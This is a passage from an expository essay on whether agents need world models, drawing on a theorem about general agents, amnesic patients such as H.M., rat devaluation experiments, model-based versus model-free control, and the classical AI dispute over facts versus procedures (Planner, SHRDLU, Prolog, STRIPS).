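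Yet the table wouldn't help this robot fetch a parcel from the next room. The robot couldn't tell a passer-by how likely the red button was to open the door, because the table doesn't list that probability. And if an electrician rewired the button, the engineer would have to correct many separate entries. These entries share no internal cause, so the robot doesn't even have tacit knowledge of the probability in Davies's sense. An observer can therefore recover information from an agent's policy even when the agent can't use that information for anything else.

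Defenders of a stronger conclusion can reply that the table robot isn't general. The theorem as stated covers agents that are competent at *all* goals up to depth n, and Cifuentes notes that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. No table could hold them all, so a real agent would need a compact way to generate its choices, and the most compact way may well be to store the transition probabilities once and calculate from them. This is plausible, but it's a separate argument about memory and learning, because the proof requires only the small set of goals.

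*General agents contain world models* claims only that the policy encodes a world model. It does not claim that the agent uses the model to plan, and it makes no claim about what the agent knows. Other descriptions of the work go further. The plain-language summary of *General agents need world models* concludes that there is "no capability without understanding", and Richens and colleagues' conference poster is headed "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The table robot is a counterexample to the first slogan if understanding includes the ability to use what one understands. The second is true only if "model-free" means lacking information about how the world works. Engineers may still be able to build a general agent without giving it a separate model, which is much of what Brooks wanted.

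### Which goals, and which kind of model

Harwood and colleagues also object that the theorem's goals are unnatural. No customer asks a courier to press a button fifty times and bet on how often the door will open. Such goals are questions about probabilities phrased as tasks, so an agent that does well at them will unsurprisingly have information about the probabilities. Cifuentes shows that simpler goals are enough, but these are still bets, such as a choice between making the door open several times in a row and having it stay shut several times in a row.

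The objection doesn't refute the theorem, because a fully general agent ought to manage odd goals too, but it limits what the theorem implies for agents that are merely good at ordinary work. As Nayebi notes, no theorem can prove that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

A narrower theorem suits such agents better. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent that can reliably bring about a certain set of intended results must have a partial world model that covers the actions leading to those results. A robot arm that reliably picks up blocks within reach must have information about what its grasp does there, but it doesn't need information about what would happen if it tried to grasp a block across the room. In simulated tabletop tasks, planners with partial models considered fewer actions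 and earned higher rewards than planners with full ones.

The model the observer recovers has the right content for instrumental knowledge, since it describes what each action brings about, but it doesn't fully describe causes. Suppose pressing red usually makes a door open and a lamp light up at the same moment. The transition probabilities could be the same whether the door switches on the lamp or the lamp's circuit releases the door. An agent can reach all its goals in that building with no information about which is true, but if someone removed the lamp, it would need to know. *General agents contain world models* therefore concludes that adapting to changed surroundings takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same surroundings.

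An agent might also be able to use the observer's method on itself. Suppose the engineer gives the table robot a routine that looks up the robot's own first moves for the red button and finds the value of k at which they switch. If the routine halved the range each time, it would need about six look-ups. The robot could then tell the passer-by that red opens the door about nine times in ten, and a planner could use the same figure to fetch the parcel. The engineer would have added only a procedure for using information about the door that the robot already contained.

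## Experiments on people and animals

The table robot had information about the door that it could use for only one purpose. Similarly, some people with brain damage get better at a task from one day to the next without remembering that they have done it before. Other patients remember the practice but don't get better. Much of the evidence that brains store facts and skills separately comes from these two groups. The evidence on instrumental knowledge comes mostly from rats.

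### Facts lost and skills kept

In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus, along with neighbouring tissue, from both sides of the brain of a man known to researchers as H.M. The operation relieved his epilepsy but left him almost unable to form lasting memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner later asked him to draw a line between two outlines of a star, one inside the other, while he could see the star and his hand only in a mirror. This is hard at first because the hand has to move the opposite way from how it looks. H.M. became faster and made fewer errors over three days, though each day he did not remember having done the task before.

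Milner reported no results from healthy people, so her experiment couldn't show whether H.M. learned at a normal rate. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) made that comparison and found that amnesic patients learned mirror tracing as well as healthy people did, kept the skill overnight and could apply it to a new pattern. H.M. still had the skill about a year later.

In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire showed that the separation seen in mirror drawing, a skill of the hand, also applies to reading. As *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes, eight amnesic patients and six controls read groups of three mirror-reversed words over three days and again 13 weeks later. The patients' reading sped up at the same rate as the controls' and stayed fast. The controls did better only on repeated groups of words, because they could remember the words. Cohen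 and Squire concluded that the nervous system reflects Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. The psychologist John Anderson built a similar division into ACT, his computer model of the mind.

H.M. could still learn some new facts, though. Five years after the operation he moved to a new house, and he later drew an accurate floor plan of it from memory. He had presumably learned the layout by walking from room to room thousands of times.

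### Why the opposite failure matters

In psychology, a dissociation occurs when brain damage impairs one ability but spares another. A single dissociation is weak evidence for two memory systems, because damage to a single system that serves both abilities could produce the same result.

Suppose the brain has only one memory, which works like the stored-value robot's update rule. A healthy memory moves halfway towards each new observation, and an amnesic patient's moves a twentieth of the way. After a single event, the healthy memory has covered 50% of the distance and the patient's only 5%, so the patient seems to have forgotten it. After 60 repetitions, the patient's memory has covered about 95%, so the patient has the skill. A single memory would also explain H.M.'s floor plan. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* discusses this explanation, although its measurements suggested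 that amnesic people learn quickly, not slowly.

A second group of patients with the opposite problem would be much harder to explain this way. Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, found such a group using a weather forecasting game. On each trial the player sees one, two or three of four cards (14 possible combinations) and guesses rain or sunshine. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* gives the odds in a typical version. One card goes with rain 75% of the time and another with sunshine 75% of the time, while the other two each favour one outcome by only 57% to 43%. Remembering a particular trial helps little, because the same cards may be followed by different weather next time. Players learn gradually from being right or wrong.

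Amnesic patients learned to forecast normally but remembered very little about the training. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, remembered the training well but failed to learn to forecast. This double dissociation is evidence against the idea that both tasks use one memory and remembering facts simply takes more of it. If that were true, the Parkinson's patients would have had too little memory for the facts as well.

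So the two tasks depend on at least partly different brain structures, though what those structures do is less certain. The amnesic patients performed normally for only about the first 50 trials, according to *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding*. Price, in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, found that healthy older adults also did badly at the weather task, and concluded that it relies on explicit processes, such as testing hypotheses about the cards. If so, the task doesn't depend on procedural knowledge alone. Shohamy and colleagues (2004) link the Parkinson's patients' difficulty to learning from feedback after each trial, which would be a narrower problem than losing the ability to learn skills.

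### What the patients had to hear again each day

H.M. needed to be told what to do before he could start tracing the star. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, point out that he received verbal instructions every time and used them. They also cite an experiment by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, who gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose purpose they couldn't work out by looking. The patients got better at handling the tools from day to day, but only if someone explained the tools again each day. A person who needs that explanation every time would hardly count as skilled.

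Stanley and Krakauer think the improvement the patients kept overnight was in "motor acuity", meaning their movements had become smoother and less variable. They compare this to getting better with practice at judging the tilt of a line, and deny that it is knowledge. On their account, a skill like tennis combines acuity with knowledge of facts about what to do, and both keep growing with practice.

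Another of H.M.'s tasks fits this division. He practised tracing a route through a maze and got faster, but he made as many errors as before, so he had learned how to move through the maze but not which way to turn. He also never learned the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, where nearly all the skill is in choosing the right move.

Stanley and Krakauer's point about instructions explains how H.M. could do the mirror task, but not why he did it better on the third day than on the first, since the instructions hadn't improved. They accept that something other than knowledge of facts improved. As *Knowledge How* notes, their opponents can therefore make a weaker claim, that knowing how is not *only* declarative knowledge, and Stanley and Krakauer seem to agree with it. The weather task is harder for them to explain, because the amnesic patients got better at choosing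 an answer, not at moving. But if Price is right about how people play, those patients could have tested simple rules as they went along.

Nobody has fully explained what H.M. carried over from day to day. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* (Tsay, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which healthy people report where they mean to aim before reaching for targets under mirror reversal. Deliberate aiming accounts for over 90% of their learning. H.M. may have worked out such a strategy in each session and then forgotten it. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* reports that the brain's automatic correction of movements works against success in mirror tasks even after a few days of practice, so it is unlikely to have taken the strategy's place.

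Facts that belong to a skill may also survive when other facts are lost. Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory* reports on L.S.J., an amnesic woman who had been skilled in art, music, aviation and driving. She had lost much of her knowledge of who painted famous pictures and which logos belonged to which companies, but she kept factual knowledge connected with practising her skills. The brain may therefore sort some knowledge by its use as well as by whether it is a fact or a skill.

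### Would the rat still press?

Every patient in these experiments was trying to do what the experimenter asked, so the results can't separate acting for a goal from acting out of habit. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to separate the two in rats. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then removed the lever and fed some of the rats the earned pellets, followed by an injection that made them ill, until the rats refused to eat those pellets. Other rats went through the same treatment with the free pellets. When the lever was returned, pressing it no longer produced food, and the rats that had learned to refuse the earned pellets pressed it less than those that had learned to refuse the free ones.

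The test has to take place without food. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) explain in *Hierarchical Action Control* that if a press still delivered the unpleasant pellet, even a habit would quickly weaken, because the pellet would punish each press. The stored-value robot eventually stopped pressing in the same way after the customer cancelled. With no pellets, a rat can press less from the start only by combining two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now unpleasant.

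The free pellets serve as a control. All the rats had come to dislike a food they used to eat in that box, so a general distaste for the box couldn't explain the difference. The difference depended on whether pressing had produced the disliked food.

In 1982 Adams showed that the effect depends on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less once the food had been made unpleasant. Rats that had earned 500 wouldn't eat the unpleasant food, but they still pressed about as often as rats whose food was still good. The extra training had apparently turned the pressing into a habit.

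Most rats fall between these extremes. In experiments that Dickinson described in 1985, rats pressed less after devaluation but didn't stop. Butterfill (2022), in *Lecture 02*, treats this as a puzzle, because a pure habit shouldn't have weakened and a purely goal-directed action should have stopped. Butterfill answers that both processes can drive the same press. Dickinson and Pérez likewise hold that the two systems add together.

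### Tests for belief and desire

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed two criteria for calling an animal's action intentional. The animal must desire the outcome and believe that the action causes it. Experimenters test for the desire by devaluing the outcome, and for the belief by changing the contingency, which is the extent to which food depends on pressing.

One measure of contingency is the difference between two probabilities:

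ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose a rat that presses in a given second gets a pellet with probability 0.1, and otherwise gets nothing, so ΔP = 0.1. The experimenter then starts giving free pellets, also with probability 0.1, in every second when the rat doesn't press. Now ΔP = 0 and pressing is pointless. Food still follows a press as often as before, so the change should have little effect on a habit that each rewarded press strengthens, but rats press less if they have learned what pressing does.

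A sensible-looking action can fail this test. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger reported on chicks whose food bowl retreated twice as fast as they approached it and came towards them twice as fast as they backed away. The chicks had to walk away from the food to get it, but they kept running after it. They clearly wanted the food, and in ordinary surroundings an observer would have said they approached it because they knew this would get them fed, but here it looked as if the sight of food simply made them approach.

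"Belief" may still be too strong a word for what the rats have. *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making* (Shea, Krug and Tobler, 2008) compares two ways of writing down a restaurant order. If the waiter writes "142", the chef knows to make Sichuan beef with rice, but no part of "142" stands for beef. If the waiter writes the order in words, the chef can also add up how many portions of beef the whole table wants. A rat might represent "pressing brings pellets" in the first way, with no separate parts for pressing and pellets. If it could use this representation for little besides deciding whether to press, it would have instrumental knowledge without much declarative knowledge. Shea and colleagues think there is preliminary evidence that people, at least, use representations with reusable parts when they pursue goals.

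### Does practice erase the knowledge?

When overtrained rats keep pressing the lever, the experiment has failed to find a difference between two groups. Balleine and Dezfouli object that researchers too readily attribute any such failure to habit. A rat might keep pressing because it is confused, has forgotten which food the lever brings, or can't combine its belief with its desire. In each case, goal-directed control would have failed, and the rat might not have formed a habit.

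Lesions provide better evidence. Damage to the dorsomedial striatum, near the middle of the brain, makes rats insensitive to both devaluation and changes in contingency. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, further out, has the opposite effect, so even well-trained rats keep acting according to what the food is worth. This is another double dissociation, this time between two ways of controlling the same lever press.

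Overtrained rats also don't seem to have lost their knowledge of what the lever does. If pressing delivers the unpleasant food again, they stop about as fast as less practised rats, unless their goal-directed system is disabled. Habit can apparently keep a rat from using knowledge it still has. One reason, Balleine and Dezfouli suggest, is that practised movements are so fast that a rat may finish one before its goal-directed system gets involved.

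They also doubt that the two systems simply compete. In one experiment, rats learned to perform one action for one food and then a second action for another food, always in that order. The experimenters stopped rewarding both actions until the rats gave up, then gave them the first food for free. The rats responded with the second action, as if eating the first food had been the signal for the next step, although repeating the first action would have made more sense if they wanted more of that food. They did this even if the first food had lost its value. But devaluing the food that an action earned made rats perform that action less vigorously. So a trigger may select an action, and what the animal currently wants may then affect how vigorously it performs it.

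### Two controllers in machine-learning terms

In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan published a theory of how a brain might choose between planning and using stored values. The courier robots' methods come from their description of these two processes. They identified goal-directed action with model-based control, which searches through a world model, and habit with model-free control, which looks up stored values. The terms "model-based" and "model-free" come from research on reinforcement learning in machines. In this theory, the animal follows whichever controller has the less uncertain estimate of an action's value.

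This could explain overtraining. A planner makes good use of a few observations, but its search is laborious and introduces errors that practice doesn't remove. A stored value needs many rewards to become reliable, but can then be very reliable. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after *n* presses the stored value's uncertainty is 10/√*n* and the planner's is 0.6 + 1/√*n*. After 100 presses, the uncertainties are 1.0 and 0.7, so the planner controls the action. After 500 presses, they are about 0.45 and 0.64, so the stored value controls it. The switch happens at 225 presses, where the two uncertainties are equal.

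Dickinson and Pérez explain the same finding differently. They think a rat's belief about the lever comes from the correlation it experiences between how fast it presses and how fast food arrives. A new rat varies how fast it presses, so the correlation is easy to detect. A practised rat presses at a steady rate and rarely finds out what happens when it slows down, so its belief fades and habit takes over. The other theory is that habit takes over because stored values have become trustworthy. That theory more easily explains why overtrained rats with dorsolateral damage still respond to devaluation.

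Shea and colleagues describe evidence that dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells release, broadcasts an error signal in the brain. This signal is much like the gap between result and stored number that the stored-value robot learns from. Parkinson's disease kills cells that produce dopamine, which would explain why patients have trouble learning from trial-by-trial feedback.

Psychologists often test which method people use by giving them a two-stage choice. Suppose button A usually leads to the green room and button B usually leads to the yellow room, but each sometimes leads to the other room. A player presses A, lands in the yellow room by chance, and finds money there. A player who relies on stored values will tend to press A again, because pressing A led to money. A player with a world model will switch to B, because B usually leads to the yellow room.

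Most people's choices are a mixture of the two. Balleine and Dezfouli warn that this mixture may not reveal two controllers, because the analysis assumes that players see the game as the experimenter does. A player who plans carefully but is wrong about where the buttons lead could look like someone relying on stored values.

### Habits are hard to produce in people

It is unclear whether extra training turns actions into habits in people, as it seems to in rats. A 2009 study seemed to show that it does. After three days of pressing buttons for snacks, people kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, whereas people with one day of training did not. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported that they had tried five times to produce habits by overtraining and failed each time. Two of the attempts repeated the 2009 study. Two others used versions of a task in which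 people avoided something unpleasant, and the fifth used a task in which they earned rewards.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses overtraining as a model of human habits, but it doesn't show that people have no habits. In a cinema study that Butterfill cites, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more of it than people with a weak habit, even when it was stale and they disliked it. A few days of training in a laboratory may not form habits the way years of going to the cinema do.

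People may also form habits in the laboratory that they can override given a moment to think. Tsay and colleagues describe experiments in which people reached towards one target far more often than towards others. Their later reaches bent towards the familiar target when they moved quickly, but hardly at all when they started more slowly. A devaluation test that lets people take their time could miss such a habit.

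### Giving the same tests to machines

Human and animal brains show that a single agent can have separate systems for facts, skills and goals, but not that every intelligent agent must. H.M.'s surgeon could remove one kind of memory and leave another because human brains keep them in different places. In an artificial neural network, the same connections could store both. The reason for having two controllers applies better to machines, because they also face the trade-off between the computation that planning requires and the amount of experience that stored values require.

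Devaluation and contingency tests also apply to machines, because they depend on what an agent does and not on what it is made of, but they need more care. Suppose an engineer trains a courier robot with two tables of stored values, one for when a customer wants the parcel and one for when nobody does. The robot passes the devaluation test by staying put as soon as the order is cancelled, yet it doesn't know what either button does. Adams and Dickinson's rats could hardly have passed this way, because their training had never taught them what to do about a lever whose food made them ill. To test a machine fairly, an experimenter has to change the value of an outcome in a way that the machine's training didn't cover, which is difficult to guarantee when that training covered almost everything.

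A machine that fails the test hasn't necessarily acted from habit either. It may have misunderstood the change, as Balleine and Dezfouli argue about rats. An engineer can at least look inside the machine or switch off one part at a time, which is more precise than a lesion.

The animal experiments also bear on whether knowledge needs a goal. Shea and colleagues recount a 1929 study in which rats wandered through a maze that contained no food. When food later appeared, these rats went straight to it on the first run after finding it, whereas rats new to the maze needed several runs. The first group had evidently learned the layout before it was any use for getting food. The study shows that an agent can learn how its world works before it has a goal for that knowledge to serve. But the rats had many other wants, perhaps including a wish to explore, so the study can't show that a system with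 no goals at all would learn the same thing.

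## The dispute over facts and procedures in classical AI

Programmers have to decide how a machine stores its knowledge, a choice that experimenters studying what a rat knows about a lever don't have. From the late 1950s to about 1980, when most AI programs worked by manipulating symbols, researchers disagreed over whether to write that knowledge as facts or as procedures, and both sides built programs to support their position. *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy* (Rapaport, 2001) begins with Ryle, whose philosophical work was a precursor to the dispute.

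### A program that improves by being told

John McCarthy made the case for facts at a conference in England in November 1958. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) described an "advice taker", a program that would reason from sentences in formal logic. Programmers normally instruct computers with commands, whereas people instruct each other mainly by describing the situation and adding a few commands. McCarthy granted that a machine carries out commands faster, and that commands assume nothing about what it already knows. But declarative sentences combine with earlier knowledge and have consequences that the speaker needn't spell out. Their order also matters less, so the speaker can add afterthoughts. Someone who knew nothing about how the program worked could therefore improve its behaviour by telling it something.

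McCarthy's example was a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program has facts about where things are (the car is at home, and home and the airport are in the same county) and general rules about when a person can walk or drive somewhere. One of the predicates, *canachult(x, y, z)*, means that in a situation where x holds, the man can do y, and doing y ultimately brings about z. This is instrumental knowledge written as a fact. The program deduces that walking to the car and then driving will take the man from his desk to the airport. A last premise leads to action:

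*If x holds, and doing y and then z in that situation would bring about w, and w is wanted, then do y.*

The conclusion is "do: walk to the car", and a built-in routine, which the fact robot lacked, obeys any conclusion of that form. So even a design that put as much as possible into sentences needed a step that wasn't a sentence, as Ryle would have expected. McCarthy also expected the program to obey many of its rules of thumb without reasoning about them, and guessed that the same division separates conscious from unconscious thought in people.

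The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, called the idea half-baked. He asked why the man shouldn't take a taxi or cancel his flight. His main objection was that a machine with millions of facts would have to pick out the few relevant ones before it could deduce anything. McCarthy planned to file facts under headings such as "wanting to be somewhere", and replied that general rules would keep the number of facts down. For example, one rule about driving can replace the n(n − 1)/2 sentences needed to state separately that one can drive between each pair of n places, which is 4,950 sentences for 100 places. This was a good answer about storing knowledge, but it did not explain how the machine would find the relevant facts.

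### Why the theorem provers stalled

In 1965 the logician J. Alan Robinson published resolution, a rule of inference that lets a computer eventually prove anything that follows from a set of facts in predicate logic. Cordell Green, at the Stanford Research Institute, then used it to answer questions and plan a robot's actions, much as McCarthy had imagined. The method was uniform, meaning it searched the same way whatever the facts were about.

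A uniform prover could take a very long time to find a proof. According to Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, doubling the number of facts squared the running time, so a proof that had taken 1,000 steps would take a million. Most such systems handled fewer than a hundred facts, and often fewer than ten. The rules of logic determine which facts a program may combine, but not which are worth combining. A person asked whether anyone owns Fido thinks of dogs and their owners, while a uniform prover may try any fact that fits the rules.

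In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert concluded that intelligence depends less on a few powerful methods than on a great deal of specific knowledge, including knowledge of how to use the rest. This was the view at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where both worked and where opposition to logic was strongest.

### Planner's three readings of "A implies B"

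Carl Hewitt designed Planner, a programming language developed at MIT that let programmers write knowledge as procedures. *PLANNER* (Hewitt, 1969) subordinated deduction to control for efficiency. Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, explained the procedural approach with the sentence "A implies B", which a logician reads as a statement. A Planner programmer could turn it into an instruction, "if anyone asserts A, assert B as well", or into advice, "if B is the goal, try to establish A".

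Suppose that A is "the parcel is on the van" and B is "the parcel has left the depot". The instruction makes the program record a departure whenever someone loads a parcel, even if nobody ever asks about it. The advice makes the program infer the departure only when someone asks. Both rely on the fact that A implies B, and the better choice depends on how often people at the depot ask about departures.

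To reach a goal, Planner tried the procedures whose headings matched the goal. The programmer could recommend which to try first, and without a recommendation Planner searched through all of them. Winograd gives two procedures for the goal that block X is on block Y. One looks for a block Z such that X is on Z and Z is on Y, which is a fact about "on" written as a procedure. The other clears the top of Y, grasps X, moves it over Y and lets go. The 1969 version of Planner did not distinguish between finding out that something was true and making it true, since a program could meet the goal either by showing that X was already on Y or by putting it there.

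Hewitt's second complaint about logic concerned contradictions. *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009), a later account from Hewitt's side, points out that any large body of practical knowledge contains them. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. A procedure that never uses both conflicting facts avoids this problem, though it may still have used the wrong one.

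### SHRDLU's blocks and its reasons

The most famous program of this school was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT in a smaller version of Planner. It discussed and moved simulated toy blocks on a screen. SHRDLU did store simple facts, such as that B1 is a block and supports B2, but its knowledge of how to act took the form of procedures. Winograd, in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, sets out two of them. To clear the top of X, the program:

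1. checks whether X supports anything;
2. if so, gets rid of that object and checks again;
3. if not, records that X is clear.

To grasp X, it:

1. gives up if X isn't something the hand can move;
2. stops if the hand already holds X;
3. gets rid of anything else the hand is holding;
4. moves the hand to the top of X and records that it is grasping X.

Suppose the hand holds B2, and a person asks SHRDLU to grasp B1. Each procedure calls another, and the program keeps a stack of the goals it is working on:

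- Grasp B1
  - Get rid of B2
    - Put B2 on the table
      - Put B2 at a certain empty spot
        - Move the hand there

If the person asks why it put B2 on the table, the program reads the line above and answers that it did so to get rid of B2. If the person then asks why it got rid of B2, it reads the next line up and answers that it did so to grasp B1. To answer a "how" question, it lists the steps directly below. In Winograd's sample dialogue, a person asks "why" five times in a row, and SHRDLU's answers go from getting rid of an object up to "because you asked me to".

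This trace gives SHRDLU a little explicit knowledge of its own means and ends, which the stored-value robot lacked altogether. That knowledge is limited because SHRDLU can't inspect the procedures that determine what it can do. When someone asks whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it answers that it doesn't know, but if told to stack two pyramids, it tries, fails and reports that it can't.

The trace also records only which procedure called which, not whether the called procedure helped. If Winograd had added a pointless wave of the hand to the grasping procedure, SHRDLU would have explained that it waved to grasp the block. A rat that stops pressing a lever once food comes just as often without pressing has learned that pressing no longer helps it get food, and SHRDLU's trace contains no information of this kind.

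### One rule written twice

Take the rule "all birds fly, except ostriches". In logic it becomes two facts:

∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ostrich(x) → Flies(x))

∀x (Ostrich(x) → ¬Flies(x))

The first formula states that anything that is a bird and not an ostrich flies, and the second that no ostrich flies. A programmer could instead write a procedure:

*To find out whether x flies: if the records list x as an ostrich, answer no. Otherwise, if they list x as a bird, answer yes. Otherwise, answer "don't know".*

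Suppose the only record of Pip lists it as a bird. After two look-ups, the procedure returns that Pip flies. A theorem prover can't reach that conclusion from the two facts, however long it runs, because nobody has stated that Pip isn't an ostrich. The procedure treats every bird as a non-ostrich unless the records list it as an ostrich. This is usually correct, but it fails when an ostrich is recorded only as a bird.

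Suppose instead that we know Pip is a bird and can't fly. The first formula then implies that Pip is an ostrich. If we know that Pip can't fly and isn't an ostrich, the formula implies that Pip isn't a bird. Nobody wrote it with these inferences in mind. The procedure supports neither, so a programmer who wanted them would have to write two more procedures.

Then someone points out that penguins don't fly either. The programmer can add a check for penguins to the procedure, but must put it before the line that answers yes for every bird, or it will never run. In the logical version, adding a sentence about penguins leads to a contradiction as soon as the records mention an actual penguin, because the first formula still implies that penguins fly. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so the programmer has to rewrite the first formula. The facts are therefore less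 independent than they look.

### Modularity against interaction

Winograd had built the leading example of the procedural approach, but in 1975 he published an analysis of the advantages of both. In the declarative form, a programmer writes a fact once and the system can use it in many ways, as with Pip. Declarative knowledge is also easier to add to and communicate, because people state much of what they know in sentences. The procedural form lets a programmer control inference by specifying which knowledge to use, when, and in what order. Some knowledge, such as how to handle a block, is also hard to state in any other way.

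Winograd thought that the underlying trade-off was between modularity and interaction. People can add or change one piece of a modular system without thinking about the rest. In an interactive system, the pieces direct each other, which makes the system fast, but changing one piece may disrupt others. In the 1974 lectures, Winograd describes formal logic and programs as opposite extremes in much the same way. He notes that a logical fact is valid whatever else the system contains, whereas changing one subroutine can have far-reaching effects on those that call it.

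The most useful result of the dispute was probably that it turned a disagreement about the nature of knowledge into a choice that depends on the task. For example, a machine that must take advice from strangers needs modularity, while one that has to catch a falling block needs its knowledge already arranged for that purpose.

Researchers also looked for a form that combined the advantages of facts and procedures. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) argued that the units of knowledge should be larger, with facts and procedures more closely connected. He called these units frames. A frame gathers what a system knows about one concept. In Winograd's example, the frame for "pay" describes paying as a kind of giving. It therefore inherits a giver, a receiver and a thing given, and adds that the thing is money and the reason is a debt. The frame can also hold a special procedure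 for recognising payments quickly, which takes precedence over the general method.

Frames handle exceptions such as penguins easily. The bird frame has the entry "flies", the ostrich frame overrides it, and a programmer can add a penguin frame that does the same without changing the others. But "birds fly" is now a default that any more specific frame may override, so a system can no longer infer that a flightless bird must be an ostrich. Frames also began as a research programme, and Winograd admitted in 1974 that there was no working system yet.

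### Hayes, Kowalski and Prolog

Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author on the problem of the safe, defended logic throughout the 1970s. He mainly argued that the critics had confused a language with a program. Predicate logic specifies what a sentence means, in terms of how the world must be for it to be true, but it doesn't specify how a machine should search for proofs. If resolution provers searched badly, someone should write a better prover. Hayes later argued that frames were mostly a new notation for what logic could already express.

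Hayes also demanded that any respectable knowledge system come with a precise account of what its expressions mean. Wilks (1974) objected in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm* that nobody had ever given exact truth conditions for an interesting piece of ordinary discourse, and that the demand would therefore confine researchers to toy worlds.

Hayes was right that slow search doesn't discredit the language, but a machine needs more from its knowledge than a clear meaning. *What is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) distinguishes the inferences a representation sanctions from those it recommends. The logical version of the bird rule sanctions the inference that a flightless bird is an ostrich, but doesn't recommend drawing it. The procedure recommends concluding that Pip flies, which the logical version doesn't sanction until someone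 adds that Pip isn't an ostrich. Davis and colleagues add that sound reasoning from an inaccurate description of the world still leads to errors, so it can be sensible to give up some soundness for speed.

Robert Kowalski, who worked on theorem proving at Edinburgh, summed up the relation between the two sides in a formula:

algorithm = logic + control

The logic is what the program knows about the problem, and the control is how it uses that knowledge. For example, Mary is Tom's grandparent if she is a parent of one of Tom's parents. To find Tom's grandparents, a program can look up his two parents and then look up the parents of each, which takes three look-ups. Or it can go through a register of a million people and check the grandchildren of each. Both methods use the same logic with different control. Kowalski complained that a procedural language like Planner mixed the two, which made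 the logic hard to pick out.

Kowalski also showed that one kind of logical sentence, the *Horn clause*, can be read as a procedure as it stands. A clause of the form "A if B and C" states a fact, but a machine can also treat it as the instruction "to establish A, establish B and then C". Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille used this idea in the programming language Prolog in 1972–73. Credit for Prolog is disputed. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), another account from Hewitt's side, presents it as a restricted version of Planner. *The Logic Programming Paradigm and Prolog* traces it to logic and automated deduction instead, and suggests that it outlasted its rivals because it was the simplest and most versatile.

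Prolog settled the dispute only in part, as the bird rule shows. A Prolog programmer can write "X flies if X is a bird and the program can't show that X is an ostrich". When asked what flies, Prolog finds a bird, such as a robin, fails to show that it's an ostrich and returns it as an answer. If the programmer swaps the two conditions, Prolog first looks for any ostrich, and if the records contain one, it reports that nothing flies. The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic, but it does in Prolog, so the programmer still has to think about procedure. Prolog also can't infer from this rule that a flightless bird is an ostrich.

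### STRIPS and knowledge of what actions do

An agent has to keep its facts up to date as it acts, and this was laborious in logic. Bobrow's *Dimensions of Representation* (1975) gives the example of a cup of coffee that someone pushes off a table. The cup has moved, the table hasn't, and the coffee is no longer in the cup. A theorem prover can't assume that the table stayed put, so it needs a statement that says so. With 10 actions and 50 properties, it may need nearly 500 statements in total to specify what each action leaves unchanged. Researchers called this the frame problem, which is unrelated to Minsky's frames.

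In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, at the Stanford Research Institute, got round most of it with STRIPS, a planning program for a robot called Shakey. STRIPS describes each action by what must hold beforehand, which facts the action makes false and which it makes true. It assumes that everything else stays the same. For the courier robot's red button, the description would be:

- **Conditions:** the robot is at the door; the door is shut
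- **Delete:** the door is shut
- **Add:** the door is open

Suppose the goal is for the robot to be in the storeroom. The program looks for an action that adds this fact and finds "go through the door". That action requires an open door, so opening the door becomes a new goal, and the program finds "press red".

McCarthy had already written knowledge of actions and outcomes as sentences on paper. STRIPS was the first influential program to give this knowledge its own format, separate from any goal. SHRDLU's grasping procedure is a recipe for one goal, and the rest of the program can't use it to find out what each step achieves. A STRIPS description is declarative in form, but agents with different goals can use it as instrumental knowledge. The courier could use it to open the door, and the guard robot, whose goal is to keep the door shut, could use the same entry to predict which button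 to avoid.

The format treats every press as certain to work, so it can't represent the courier's 0.9 probability. Its fixed lists also handle side effects poorly. Unless the description of pushing the cup mentions coffee, the program will still record the cup as full after it falls. Shakey also needed separate routines to turn its wheels, because a list of effects only describes what an action changes.

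### What a working program proves

SHRDLU proved that procedures and a small store of facts are enough for a sensible conversation about blocks, but not that procedures are necessary, that people work the same way, or that the method would extend to the world outside. Wilks doubted that it would. SHRDLU had a vocabulary of about 175 words, and its definition of "pick up" was a procedure for lifting a block, which is no help in understanding "I picked up my bags from the platform and ran for the train". Consequences also follow with certainty in the blocks world, whereas people who read that soldiers fired at some women and "several fell" rely on what tends to happen to work out who fell. By 1974 Winograd had dropped the program and started again on different principles, although, as Wilks remarked, nobody had shown that the program was fundamentally wrong.

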